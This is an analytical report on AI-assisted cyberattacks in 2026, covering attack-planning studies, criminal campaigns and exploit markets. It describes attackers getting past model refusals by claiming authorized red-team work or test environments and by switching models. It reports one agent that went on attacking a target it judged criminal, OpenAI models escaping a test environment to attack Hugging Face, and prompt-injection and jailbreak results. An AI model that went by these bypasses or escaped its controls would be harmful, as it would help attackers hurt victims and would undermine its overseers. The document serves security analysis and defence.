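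Frenos gave each model information about the target, the access the attacker already had, the available actions and a goal. The model had to arrange the actions into a sequence that would achieve the goal, and the researchers used a simulation to check whether the plan would work, according to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*. The study's 16,980 tests consisted of 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at complete plans and 576 simulated runs.

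| Models | Successful attempts at a complete plan |
|---|---|
| Three strongest frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best open-weight model from outside the US | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

With about 250 attempts per model on average, the gap between the strongest models and the rest is too large to be due to chance. The open-weight results matter because a company can ban an attacker's account, as OpenAI did after the Mexican intrusions, but it can't withdraw a model that the attacker has already downloaded.

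An attacker could partly make up for a weaker model by trying again. If attempts were independent, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one of five plans from the model that scored 36.2% would work (1 − 0.638⁵ ≈ 0.89). That estimate is probably too high, because a model that misunderstands a problem may fail at it every time. Frenos therefore reports separately how many attack routes a model solved at least once and how often its attempts succeeded.

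The attacker also has to know which of the five plans works. A smart contract thief can test plans on a copy of the blockchain, but an attacker can't copy a water plant that way. Trying the plans on the real plant might stop a pump or alert the operators before the attacker finds the one that works.

Frenos found that models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. It stressed that the study doesn't show that AI can choose a target and attack it without human direction. But Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers used a fairly simple setup, so the models might do better with tools that give them more context and feedback.

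### Does the attacker still have to understand the process?

The Booz Allen test is the best evidence that AI is removing the need for process knowledge. Its models learned about the equipment by examining it. One noticed a protective relay, flagged it as critical to safety, and worked out how to impersonate a device that the relay was trying to contact. A human attacker without specialist training would probably have missed all of this.

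Gartner analyst Katell Thielemann told TechTarget that AI can absorb technical drawings and process manuals from public sources, which would let hacktivists or anyone else determined enough learn about control loops. The security company Kaspersky thinks industrial firms are adding to the information available to AI by giving their operational technology (OT) problems to public models, and that attackers will eventually benefit.

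But much of this knowledge is general, such as what a gateway does or how a type of controller communicates. Wrecking the boiler in the earlier example requires knowledge of one particular plant. A model could find some of that in the plant's controllers and drawings, but how the equipment will behave when someone interferes with it may not be written down anywhere. Triton's developers apparently failed because they lacked this knowledge.

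None of the evidence from 2026 shows AI supplying this last kind of knowledge. The attempt in Monterrey failed to get past a password, before any knowledge of the process could matter. In the Siemens advisory, the agencies report scripts and preparation but no physical effect. Frenos gave its models the possible actions and the goal, so the study tested whether they could put the steps in order, not whether they could discover how an unfamiliar plant works.

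So far, AI has mainly made the control network easier to reach. That alone could lead to many more outages, because an attacker can stop a controller or lock out its operators without understanding the process it runs. In an example with invented figures, 1,000 intruders break into the office networks of industrial companies. Twenty of them know enough to recognise a way into the control system, and one in ten of those, or two intruders, gets through. If AI lets 500 recognise it and one in ten still gets through, the total rises to 50. The additional 48 could stop machines but would have little idea how to cause a particular kind of damage.

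So if more attackers got into control networks, crude attacks would probably become more common. The consequences could still be serious, particularly at utilities without a full water tower or staff who can run the pumps by hand. Some processes are also easy for attackers to understand. In a recent case in France, Yeni Şafak reports, hackers manipulated supermarkets' refrigeration systems to spoil food and start fires.

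A harder test would give a model access to a running process it has never seen, with safety systems active and operators watching, and ask it to damage a specific machine. If models succeeded reliably, plant owners could no longer rely on an attacker's ignorance of the process to protect them.

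## Amateurs, criminals and states that attack with AI agents

With AI, the intruder in Monterrey needed less skill to try to reach an industrial system. It is harder to say whether AI makes attacks more sophisticated in general, because it can have different effects on the skill needed to start, the best attack anyone can achieve and the number of attacks.

As a hypothetical example, suppose criminals make 100 attacks a year, 20 of them elaborate. AI then lets beginners join in, which raises the total to 1,000, and helps skilled groups make 40 elaborate attacks instead of 20. The typical attack is now cruder, because the elaborate share has fallen from 20% to 4%, but defenders face twice as many elaborate attacks.

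### Four criminal campaigns of 2026

| Campaign | Attacker | Human input | Reported result | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 companies, reported in June | An amateur | Often vague instructions, over more than 1,000 sessions | Break-ins at 14 or more companies | Whether he made any money |
| Online retailers, from July | Probably Chinese criminals, according to Gambit Security | 1,951 instructions in 260 sessions | More than 600,000 payment records | How deep each break-in went |
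| Latin American financial institutions, reported in October | CyberCartel, a gang active since at least 2012 | Little, according to the security company Straiker | Passwords, customer data and access to some bank accounts | How many of more than 400 targets the gang breached |
| Payment companies, November | Unknown | Short instructions | 737,793 card numbers | How many of the cards still worked |

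For three of these campaigns, investigators had the attackers' own files. Agents that write and run code keep logs on the computer where they run, and the logs include what the user typed. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, has collected many such logs because attackers left them where others could find them.

As in Monterrey, the files show how much of the work the AI did. But they come from attackers careless enough to lose them, so they probably make attackers who use AI look less competent than they are. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in Talos's collection had all levels of skill and mostly used closed models, which run on their developer's servers. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own hardware may be harder to catch this way.

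### The amateur

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the malware research group OALABS, describes the first campaign. The attacker ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on a server he had already broken into. The server's owner, an acquaintance of the group, noticed the intrusion and copied the attacker's working folder.

An amateur attacker used Claude and Codex to breach 14 companies. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that his instructions were vague and full of typing errors. According to *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (Help Net Security, 2026), Claude supplied the missing details. It researched services that were exposed to the internet, looked for weaknesses in them, wrote the exploit code and checked that it worked.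 Claude objected nine times and Codex once, at most one objection per hundred sessions. The attacker got past these objections by claiming that he was running an "authorized redteam exercise", a test in which a company pays people to attack it.

The attacks were well beyond the attacker's own skill, since they contained custom code he couldn't have written. He may not have been a complete beginner, because he had taken over the server before he installed the agents there, but an AI system may have helped with the takeover too.

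It is less clear whether he gained anything. OALABS discusses stealing Bitcoin wallets and researching access brokers, who buy and sell entry to hacked networks, as ways for him to make money. *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, a summary by the incident-tracking website Rankiteo, says that nobody has confirmed any financial exploitation. Florêncio and Herley described the same difficulty in making money from stolen passwords.

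The logs also revealed his identity and location in Addis Ababa, according to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*. In the profit formula, the agents raised p and lowered c, but did much less to raise G. His expected punishment must have been higher than a careful professional's.

### The experienced gang

CyberCartel had been attacking Latin American businesses for more than a decade before it used AI agents. The gang used Claude, xAI's Grok and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* in Tom's Hardware. It told the models they were working in test environments. If one model refused, the gang tried another, and if that one also refused, the gang had the agents deploy ready-made malware.

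AI seems to have replaced labour for this gang. The gang had other ways to attack when the models refused its requests, and Straiker says AI gave it the speed to attack more institutions. Straiker's figure of more than 400 targets would be stronger evidence of that increase if anyone had published how many the gang attacked in a similar period before it used AI.

Tom's Hardware reported in a headline that the gang stole from over 400 institutions, but Business Today notes that this figure counts the institutions targeted, and that nobody has independently verified Straiker's findings across all of them. Straiker found a database with thousands of records, including account details and passwords, but the institutions' names are not public. Anthropic investigated and revoked the stolen credential the gang had used to reach Claude, which gives Straiker's account some support.

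### Payment cards at a few dollars per target

The two card campaigns used the same free tools, Strix and Cairn. Strix is an AI agent for penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. Cairn coordinates several AI agents working towards a goal, such as getting into a particular website.

Gambit recovered the server that the operator of the retail campaign worked from. TechRadar's *Massive Chinese hack uses AI agents to steal over 600,000 credit cards* reports that the operator gave instructions through a third tool, Hermes, in short Chinese sentences, usually to start an attack or choose the next step. He typed seven or eight instructions per session on average.

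By his own accounts, a completed scan cost $25.46 on average, with a range from $3.13 to $79.31. He spent about $7,000 in four weeks, or $250 a day. Between 10 and 15 September, the agents compromised 27 organisations "to varying degrees". If those five days cost $1,250, he spent about $46 per compromised organisation, which would barely pay a human penetration tester to read a company's website. Leaving out his own time and any punishment, he would have broken even if each compromised organisation was worth roughly $46 to him.

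The November campaign targeted payment companies. SOCRadar, which found the attacker's files on an exposed server, reported that Strix examined 26 payment and affiliate providers and found 105 flaws, rating three critical and 13 high. TechRadar's *Thousands of Visa and Mastercard payment cards and CVVs stolen* adds that the attackers chose their victims from these results and skipped online stores that never receive payment details themselves. SOCRadar concluded with medium confidence that the attackers then used Cairn to break in and extract the data, according to iTnews' *AI agents helped steal 93,000 Australian card numbers*.

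Ubergizmo's *Single-Prompt Cyberattack* (2026) puts the cost of the models at $230.03 in total and about $3 per target. Dividing $230 among 28 scans gives about $8 each, not $3, but either amount is tiny. The stolen cards included 184,965 that were unexpired and came with their security codes. Selling those for an eighth of a cent each would have covered the cost of the models.

How much more the cards were worth is uncertain. SOCRadar checked the expiry dates and the format of the numbers but did not confirm with the card networks that the cards were live, and banks block many fraudulent payments. Thieves can also choose where to spend, so the amount they can take from a card depends on the shop with the weakest checks that accepts it. Foreign online shops account for about 4% of spending on Australian cards but more than half of the fraud, according to the industry body AusPayNet, which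 says overseas merchants don't have to meet Australia's authentication rules.

The flaws were ordinary. SOCRadar lists default signing keys, trivial database passwords, credentials that companies had published by mistake, and SQL injection, a decades-old trick in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Most of the providers that Strix scanned stayed secure. The attackers' cleverest choice was to target processors, because each one holds the card details of many shops' customers. Tom's Guide's *Hackers spent just $200 using AI* quotes SOCRadar as saying that "targeting processors multiplied the impact of these basic failures".

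Cheap agents can also do harm that doesn't benefit their operator. Gambit found that the clean-up steps in the retail operator's playbook could delete a victim's data, and that this had disrupted some companies. A shop may lose far more from a deleted database than the thief earns from its customers' cards.

### A state group with stolen cards

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that the operators of an espionage campaign, known as GTG-1002, had used its AI. Recorded Future's *The $0 Transaction That Signaled a Nation-State Cyberattack* describes the campaign as reportedly state-sponsored and explains that its operators tried to pay for the AI with stolen cards that had passed a check by a Chinese-operated card-testing service. Such services check that a card works before someone resells it, by trying it at a merchant for a tiny sum or nothing.

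A stolen card that might buy a thief a pair of shoes can therefore help a state group get access to an AI model. The stakes of the theft are much higher in the second case, even though the card's capturable value is the same small sum.

The state group behind the campaign used stolen cards to reach a commercial model, so it evidently expected some benefit from it. This bears on a 2025 prediction by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that language models would do little for states, because states already have all the skilled people they need. The benefit could be saved labour, as with CyberCartel, and saved labour matters to an intelligence service that has more targets than staff.

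### When small targets start to pay

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) is more about criminals who want money. They have had to choose between depth and breadth, or in Herley's terms between targeted and mass attacks. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could give attackers both. Their economic model is a simpler version of the profit formula, in which F is the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit, and they expect F to fall.

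A program with 10,000 users is easier to break than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier. Suppose each victim yields $1 (all figures here are invented). An exploit for the popular program costs $2 million to develop and makes a profit of $8 million. An exploit for the small program costs $30,000 and would lose $20,000, so nobody writes it. If a model cuts that cost to $3,000, the exploit makes a profit of $7,000, and there are many small programs to attack. The model doesn't have to be highly capable, because rarely used software tends to contain simple flaws that nobody has looked for.

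Models could also raise the profit per victim. Ransomware attackers make the same threat to everyone because studying each victim would cost too much. Some victims have backups and don't need to pay. A model that reads a victim's messages and looks at their photographs might find something the victim would pay much more to keep private.

To test this, Carlini and colleagues used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They compared language models with a conventional program that searches for sensitive data.

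| | Conventional program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords found | Just over 300 | More than 600 |
| Share of results that were correct | Just under 70% | Over 95% |
| Cost of searching all the emails | $1.50 | About $60 to $100 |

The model's extra finds justified their cost if a password was worth more than $0.40 to the attacker, or a credit card number more than $4.48. Herley cites accounts in which many stolen credentials sold for less, so the expensive search may not have been worthwhile for passwords alone.

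The models could also find secrets with no fixed format, which the conventional program can't look for. Without human help, one found an executive who was having an affair with another employee. Reading all the emails at ten seconds each would take a person about 1,390 hours and cost around $10,000 at the American minimum wage. The model did it for 40 to 67 cents per employee. Because no human did this personal work, the search meets Herley's condition for a mass attack.

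After finding a secret, a blackmailer still has to contact the victim, make a credible threat, collect the money and avoid arrest, and the Enron test covers none of these steps. The emails have also been public for many years, so the models may have been trained on some of them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their attacks were too expensive to use widely in 2025. They expected prices to keep falling, and noted that GPT-4o mini was more precise on this task than the original GPT-4, at a hundredth of the price.

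The retail campaign of 2026 supports half of the argument. One of its tools listed possible victims from a website ranking service and favoured sites that ran custom-built software. Such software may have only one user, so when exploits cost more to find, an exploit for it would have paid only if that user was very valuable. The operator could afford to look for flaws in these sites because each scan cost $25.

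But many of his victims, including a Fortune 500 hospitality company and a major American airline, weren't small. The software was rare but its owners were rich, which made them more lucrative targets than the small businesses and private individuals in Carlini and colleagues' argument. What he stole was also generic, since a card number sells for about the same price whoever it belongs to. Tailored blackmail of ordinary people may come later, or it may stay rare because the money is hard to collect.

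### The best attack and the attack that is enough

None of these criminal campaigns shows how good an AI-assisted attack can be. As in the threshold model, an attacker who gets in with a default key has no reason to try anything harder. Talos found that attackers had in some cases used AI to write "very sophisticated code", so the crude break-ins at the payment companies aren't the upper limit.

Some criminals were also not using the best models. The retail operator used Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models refused his requests, and CyberCartel did not appear to be using Mythos, a more capable Anthropic model. Mythos had found thousands of flaws, which security teams rushed to fix when it was released. Criminals therefore achieved less in 2026 than they could have with the best models. That gap will shrink if attackers find ways around the newer models' refusals, or if open-weight models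 catch up.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collected the best published results on several tests of agents' hacking ability in February 2026. Agents succeeded on 54.5% of the tasks in a penetration testing benchmark, but on only 12.5% in one built around known flaws in real software. On a benchmark that gives the agent a whole project and asks for an input that triggers a flaw, the best score was 28.9%. Zhuo and colleagues concluded that agents were better at writing small pieces of code than at analysing large systems. Models have improved quickly since, so these early 2026 scores are not a limit on what agents can do.

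Benchmarks leave out important parts of an attack. Zhuo and colleagues mention chaining several exploits and controlling hijacked computers after a break-in. A *test range*, an isolated network built to be attacked, can include both, as Booz Allen's simulated factory did in part. But a range usually has no staff watching for intruders and cutting them off, and the agent doesn't risk prison by attracting attention. The test also ends when the agent controls a computer, whereas a criminal would still have to turn that control into money.

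Real attackers can move on when a target proves too hard, but these tests fix the target. The retail operator could spend $25 on one company, give up and try the next. At $25.46 per attempt and a 12.5% success rate, such an attacker would break even if each success brought in about $204. A model that fails seven times out of eight may therefore look weak in a test and still be profitable to a criminal.

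AI agents can also attack without a criminal directing them. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the open internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, using another customer's unsecured service as a base. The attack wasn't for profit, so the economics of human attackers doesn't explain the choice of target.

### Counting the attacks

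The number of attacks is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody sees all of them and few counts have a baseline. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) reports that in October the security company NorForge found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels that probably belonged to malicious users. There must be others that were secured and so weren't found. TechRadar reports that one Chinese hacker used Cairn to break into more than 100 company websites in under a month.

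Adding such cases together could count some victims twice. The campaigns that came to light between September and December used the same tools, and some may share an operator.

The number of break-ins is also a poor measure of the damage. Reuters identified and contacted some of NorForge's unnamed victims. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had no indication that the hacker reached sensitive information. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the hacker had entered a separate site that held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a website that an outside supplier ran for it. If agents try everything they can reach, they will get into many places that contain nothing worth stealing.

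*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) cites increases of 135% in social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or money, and 260% in voice phishing since ChatGPT came into use. ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause these increases, but AI makes it easy to produce the fluent text and cloned voices that such scams need. Guo and colleagues also found that AI-driven attacks on people were already happening on a large scale when most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research papers.

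The campaigns of 2026 have made the second half of that finding out of date. They give good reason to think the number of attacks on software is rising too, since one person with a few thousand dollars could attack about ten companies a day. The size of the increase across all attackers is unknown.

### Do attackers benefit first?

Guo and colleagues expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. They reviewed each step of attack and defence and found that AI had so far influenced attacks more. They also based their forecast on economics and on asymmetries between attackers and defenders. They think defenders could later gain the advantage if companies assess the risks, build AI into their defences and design software to be secure from the start.

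Attackers can tolerate more failure than defenders can. Carlini and colleagues note that if 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. A defender who lets an agent repair software can't accept a repair that breaks one system in ten. Defenders also have to deal with every serious flaw, because an attacker may need only one.

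Suppose, again with invented figures, that a flaw would cost a program's owner $50,000 if exploited, and that finding and repairing it costs $2,000. The repair pays for itself if the chance of an attack is above 4%. If the program is obscure and that chance is only 1%, the owner is better off leaving the flaw alone. If cheap agents raise the chance to 10%, the repair becomes worthwhile, but attackers may have already attacked the program by the time the owner notices the change. Attackers benefit first in this example because the owner's best decision depends on what they do.

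The argument assumes that repairs are slower than attacks and that both sides get the same models at the same time. The first assumption has some support. According to PYMNTS, Bank of America's chief executive said the bank had assigned 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos and other frontier models had found. PYMNTS sees cheap agents wearing down expensive staff.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the defenders. Fixing a flaw stops everyone who would have used it, and each attacker then has to search for another. The bank's 4,000 people are also working through flaws that built up over many years, and the backlog should shrink if new software has fewer flaws.

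The second assumption is a matter of policy. Guo and colleagues recommend that AI developers give defenders early access to new models, and the bank's repairs suggest that a head start can be useful. But it only helps owners who have people to act on the results, and a payment processor with a default signing key probably doesn't have 4,000 people to do that.

### Defenders with the same agents

Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders should build attacking agents themselves to learn how an attack would unfold before a criminal does. They don't think AI developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse. An attacker can retrain an open-weight model to comply, and can divide an attack into steps that each look harmless.

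Refusals by AI models mostly didn't stop the attack campaigns of 2026. Strix's built-in instructions tell its agents that they have "FULL AUTHORIZATION" and should never question it. In the November campaign, one agent remarked that its target looked like criminal infrastructure but continued anyway, and no run ended in a refusal. Refusals did force the retail operator back to an older model, so they can reduce the quality of an attack even when they don't stop it.

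In the pessimistic case, even a diligent owner often fails to keep attackers out. Suppose a system has 20 flaws, any one of which would let an intruder in. An attacker's agent has a 50% chance of finding each flaw, and there is a 90% chance that the owner has already found and repaired it. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one remaining flaw is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the owner's chance of repairing each flaw is 99% instead, the attacker's chance falls to 10%.

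If the owner first runs the same agent the attacker will use, the two searches are no longer independent. If both runs find the same ten flaws and the owner repairs them all, the attacker finds nothing, although ten other flaws remain. If the owner repairs only eight, the attacker can still use the other two. An AI agent's results vary between runs, so in practice the two searches are neither fully independent nor identical. An owner can find more of the flaws the attacker would find by running several agents several times, which costs very little at $3 to $25 per scan.

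An owner has other advantages over a stranger. She can give the agent the source code and passwords, run it before the software goes online, and let it scan without trying to avoid detection. Zhuo and colleagues propose keeping the most capable attacking agents inside audited test ranges and using the findings to train agents that can only defend. That would limit the risk of helping criminals, but it wouldn't have made much difference to the payment companies, because the agents used to rob them were already free to download. The companies could have scanned their own systems with Strix in October for a few dollars and replaced a default key in an afternoon.

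## What hardening does to the attacks that remain: phones and language models

*Hardening* a system means making it harder to attack by removing openings such as default keys. Replacing a default key stops intruders who would have tried it, but not those who can find another way in. Under the threshold version of the effort model, hardening should leave fewer attacks, and those that remain should be more elaborate. The iPhone is a good test because Apple has hardened it for years and brokers publish what they will pay for ways to break into it.

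### Ten years of iPhone prices

A single flaw rarely gives an attacker control of a modern phone. Attackers usually need a *full chain*, a series of exploits that each get past one layer of protection. The most expensive chains are *zero-click*, meaning they work without the phone's owner tapping anything. They rely on *zero-days*, flaws the manufacturer doesn't know about. Brokers such as Zerodium, Crowdfense in the United Arab Emirates and Operation Zero in Russia buy them from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments.

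| Date | Buyer | Advertised maximum for an iPhone chain |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million, as a temporary offer |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million |
| 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million |
| November 2025 | Apple | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses |
| Early 2026 | Crowdfense | $7 million |

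*Jailbreaks wanted* (Hackett, 2015) reported the first of these offers. Reisinger (2016) reported that Zerodium had tripled its usual price of $500,000. The latest Crowdfense price comes from *Edge Under Siege*, a survey of brokers' lists by the security company TrendAI. According to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*, Crowdfense would pay more, up to $9 million, for a zero-click chain that arrives by text message.

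Leaving out Operation Zero's offer, the top price for an iPhone chain rose sevenfold in about ten years, or roughly 20% a year. Apple's own top reward also rose from the $200,000 offered in its first programme, in 2016. Apple says its newer defences make spyware attacks "drastically more expensive and difficult to develop". One of them, Memory Integrity Enforcement, blocks many attacks that corrupt a program's memory. Apple has an interest in making this claim about its defences, but a comparison with Windows supports it. In 2014, the Italian spyware company Hacking Team paid $95,000 for a flaw that gives intruders fuller control of a Windows computer they have already entered. Crowdfense now offers $100,000 for that kind of flaw. If iPhone chains had become more expensive only because buyers were richer, the price of Windows flaws should have risen more than that.

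Most of the buyers are still states. For *Mythical Beasts*, Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (2026) interviewed brokers and researchers and found that many governments buy these tools because they can't build them. Large agencies such as the US National Security Agency have their own developers, according to Lawfare. An exploit may pass through several brokers, or through a reseller who adds training and technical support. Police forces buy tools to unlock seized phones. Spyware companies sell finished products such as Pegasus. According to Cybernews' *Apple patches zero-day exploit possibly used in “extremely sophisticated” attacks*, a Serbian civil society group counted at least 14 people in Serbia targeted with Pegasus in 2026.

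### Why a price is an imperfect measure of cost

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation made with AI research agents, estimates that brokers have usually paid 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum. Some of its dates are wrong, so its figures should be used with caution, but it is useful because it separates offers from documented sales. In one documented sale, the FBI paid $900,000 in 2016 to get into a locked iPhone. The FBI already had the phone, and opening a phone in hand is easier than breaking into one remotely.

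The compilation emphasizes a case in which a manager at an American defence contractor stole eight exploits and sold them to Operation Zero for $1.3 million, about $160,000 each, which it contrasts with the broker's $20 million offer. But nobody has shown that any of the eight was a full chain for a current phone, and part of a chain sells for less than a full one. The seller also had few other customers for stolen exploits. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much Operation Zero would pay for a working chain. The United States imposed sanctions on the company in February 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, and this may reduce the number of researchers willing to sell to it.

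An exploit's price depends on what the buyer can do with it as well as how hard it was to develop. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) argues that a flaw has no intrinsic price, because its value is the access it gives a particular buyer, minus the costs of finding, maintaining and hiding it. Apple repairs the flaws it buys, while a broker's customers pay for a flaw to stay secret. This helps explain why the broker Crowdfense offers 3.5 times Apple's basic reward for what may be the same work. TrendAI, which runs hacking contests, found that brokers offer 20 to 40 times its prize money for a chain of phone exploits.

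A secret flaw can be disclosed or repaired at any time. Hacking Team paid one of its suppliers in monthly instalments, a common way to protect a buyer in case a flaw is repaired early. In July 2026, the forensics company Magnet sued a former contractor, alleging that he had helped a competitor publish a flaw that Magnet's customers used to get into iPhones. Magnet said the disclosure had reduced the flaw's value, according to NDTV Profit's *IPhone Hacking Firm Sues Ex-Worker Over Alleged Theft Of Secrets*.

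Asking prices on criminal forums are even less reliable. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) reports that someone offered an iPhone exploit chain for $17,000 in April 2026. The offer was probably a fraud, because anyone who had such a chain could have asked a broker for about 400 times as much.

Even an accurate price would overstate the cost of attacking one person, because a buyer can use the same chain many times. According to a price list leaked in 2016, NSO, the maker of Pegasus, charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for the first ten phones, or $115,000 per phone. A hundred more phones cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. Hardening raises the cost of preparation, F in the profit formula, so it deters attackers with few targets more than those with many. The number of victims has stayed low because each use risks revealing the chain to Apple.

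### Expensive attacks that become free

That restraint disappears when a chain leaks. *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, by Google's threat researchers, describes an iPhone chain that spyware companies and suspected state hackers had used since at least November 2025 against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Researchers disclosed DarkSword in March 2026, and within a week a newer version was on GitHub, where criminals could copy it.

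Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026) describes the attacks that followed, in which attackers sought passwords and cryptocurrency. One variant began infecting a phone when an ad loaded while its owner was scrolling through Instagram. Another group bought web traffic from an operation that had re-registered more than 660 expired domains, from which thousands of websites still loaded code. Those sites received an estimated 135 million visits a month, though nobody reported how many phones the group infected.

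The security company iVerify found signs of spyware on 1.07 of every 1,000 consumer iPhones and iPads it monitored, and attributed three quarters of its detections to criminals. Its customers aren't a random sample, and it sells protection against these attacks. Still, the attacks no longer fit the description Apple gave a year earlier, when it wrote that the only ones it saw came from spyware that cost millions and targeted very few people.

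These attacks are as sophisticated as when states used them, but the criminals did not need the skill or money to develop them. Updates limit the damage, because breaking into an up-to-date iPhone still takes a new chain of exploits. One campaign looked for versions 18.4 to 18.7.2 of the iPhone's software, which Apple has since replaced. But anyone who can adapt free code can break into an iPhone that still runs old software. Hardening therefore made attacks on phones rarer and more elaborate, but only until someone published one.

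Hardening phones can also send attackers to other targets. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for a way to run code on a Cisco or Fortinet firewall, about a seventieth of its top price for an iPhone exploit chain, although a firewall can give access to a company's whole network. TrendAI considers such flaws underpriced for that access and thinks this is why state hackers favour them. The low price may only mean that the flaws are easy to find, since competition keeps sellers from charging what the access is worth to a spy. Either way, a spy who wants a company's documents has little reason to pay for an attack on its director's phone, so the attacks that remain on iPhones are a poor guide to what spies do in general.

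### How long it takes to defeat a language model's safeguards

Language models have no comparable price list, so researchers measure expert time and success rates instead. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse, and a *universal* jailbreak works for many such requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two models released six months apart. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

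At an assumed $200 an hour, the cost rose from $33 to $1,400, more than fortyfold. The price of an iPhone chain took ten years to rise sevenfold. But $1,400 is still very little money, and AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and developers had put particular effort into blocking help with biological weapons. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls safeguards on models that run on their developers' servers only "modestly effective".

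For an attacker who wants an agent's money, indirect prompt injection matters more than jailbreaks. The agent has to read text from strangers to be useful, so its developer can't keep attackers away from it. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attacks on its browser agent succeeded about 1% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, it published results for Claude Opus 4.6 from a different test, in which an automated attacker learned from its failures. When the agent worked through a computer's screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. Given 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. No attack succeeded in a coding environment.

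If every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 79% after eight attempts, not 200. The agent was evidently easy to fool in some situations and very hard to fool in others, so an attacker who can choose the situation will do better than the average rate. The difference between 1% and 17.8% doesn't mean that the newer model was easier to fool, because the tasks and the attackers differed.

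### Larger models, more computing power and better attackers

A more capable model is not necessarily more robust. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked open models of different sizes. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool without training on examples of attacks. This training helped, and larger models needed fewer examples to benefit, although each example took more computation. Attackers who used more computing power succeeded more often, whether or not the model had been trained this way.

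In all the models Howe and colleagues studied, an attacker needed less compute to raise the attack's success rate than a defender needed to lower it. They thought this might reverse for much larger models, because the defender's position improved with size, but that is an extrapolation from models far smaller than today's best.

Computing power can also help defend a model while it is answering. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1 models reason for longer before they replied. In many of the tests, the success rate of attacks fell towards zero, but some attacks kept working however long the model reasoned. This defence costs money on every request, including those from honest users, so whether it is worth paying for depends, as with robust classifiers, on how many inputs come from attackers.

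Defences often look stronger in the papers that propose them than they prove to be. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had mostly used fixed sets of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In a separate contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, people defeated every defence they faced.

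The defences are still useful despite these results, because a filter that stops known attacks stops everyone who only copies them, and most of the injections found on the web were copies. So language models show part of the pattern expected from hardening. But the additional effort seems to be hours or days of work, and once an attacker has found a message that works, anyone can send it. Nasr and colleagues show what determined attackers can do, but not how much time and money such an attack would take for a criminal who has to work through an ordinary customer's account and may lose it.

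### Ways around the model

Attackers can sometimes misuse an AI agent without persuading the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published ways to break AI agents over about ten days in July 2026. One team, at Manifold Security, examined Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model act in the browser. The team found that any other extension in the user's browser could start tasks in Claude for Chrome by faking the user's click with six lines of code. Claude could then read the user's email, documents and calendar.

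The attacker first has to get the user to install an extension, and the finding includes no success rate or known victims. Manifold rated the flaw's severity high, and critical for users who let the agent act without asking. Training the model to resist prompt injection would not have helped, because the request seemed to come from its user. The flaw was in ordinary software around the model. Such software also failed when Bankr's agent lost its block on Grok's replies. As models become harder to fool, attackers have more reason to look for such flaws, some of which will be simple.

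Rescorla writes that nobody knows how to secure AI agents completely. He says current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. This lowers G in the profit formula without relying on a lower p.

### A model in which both sides use AI

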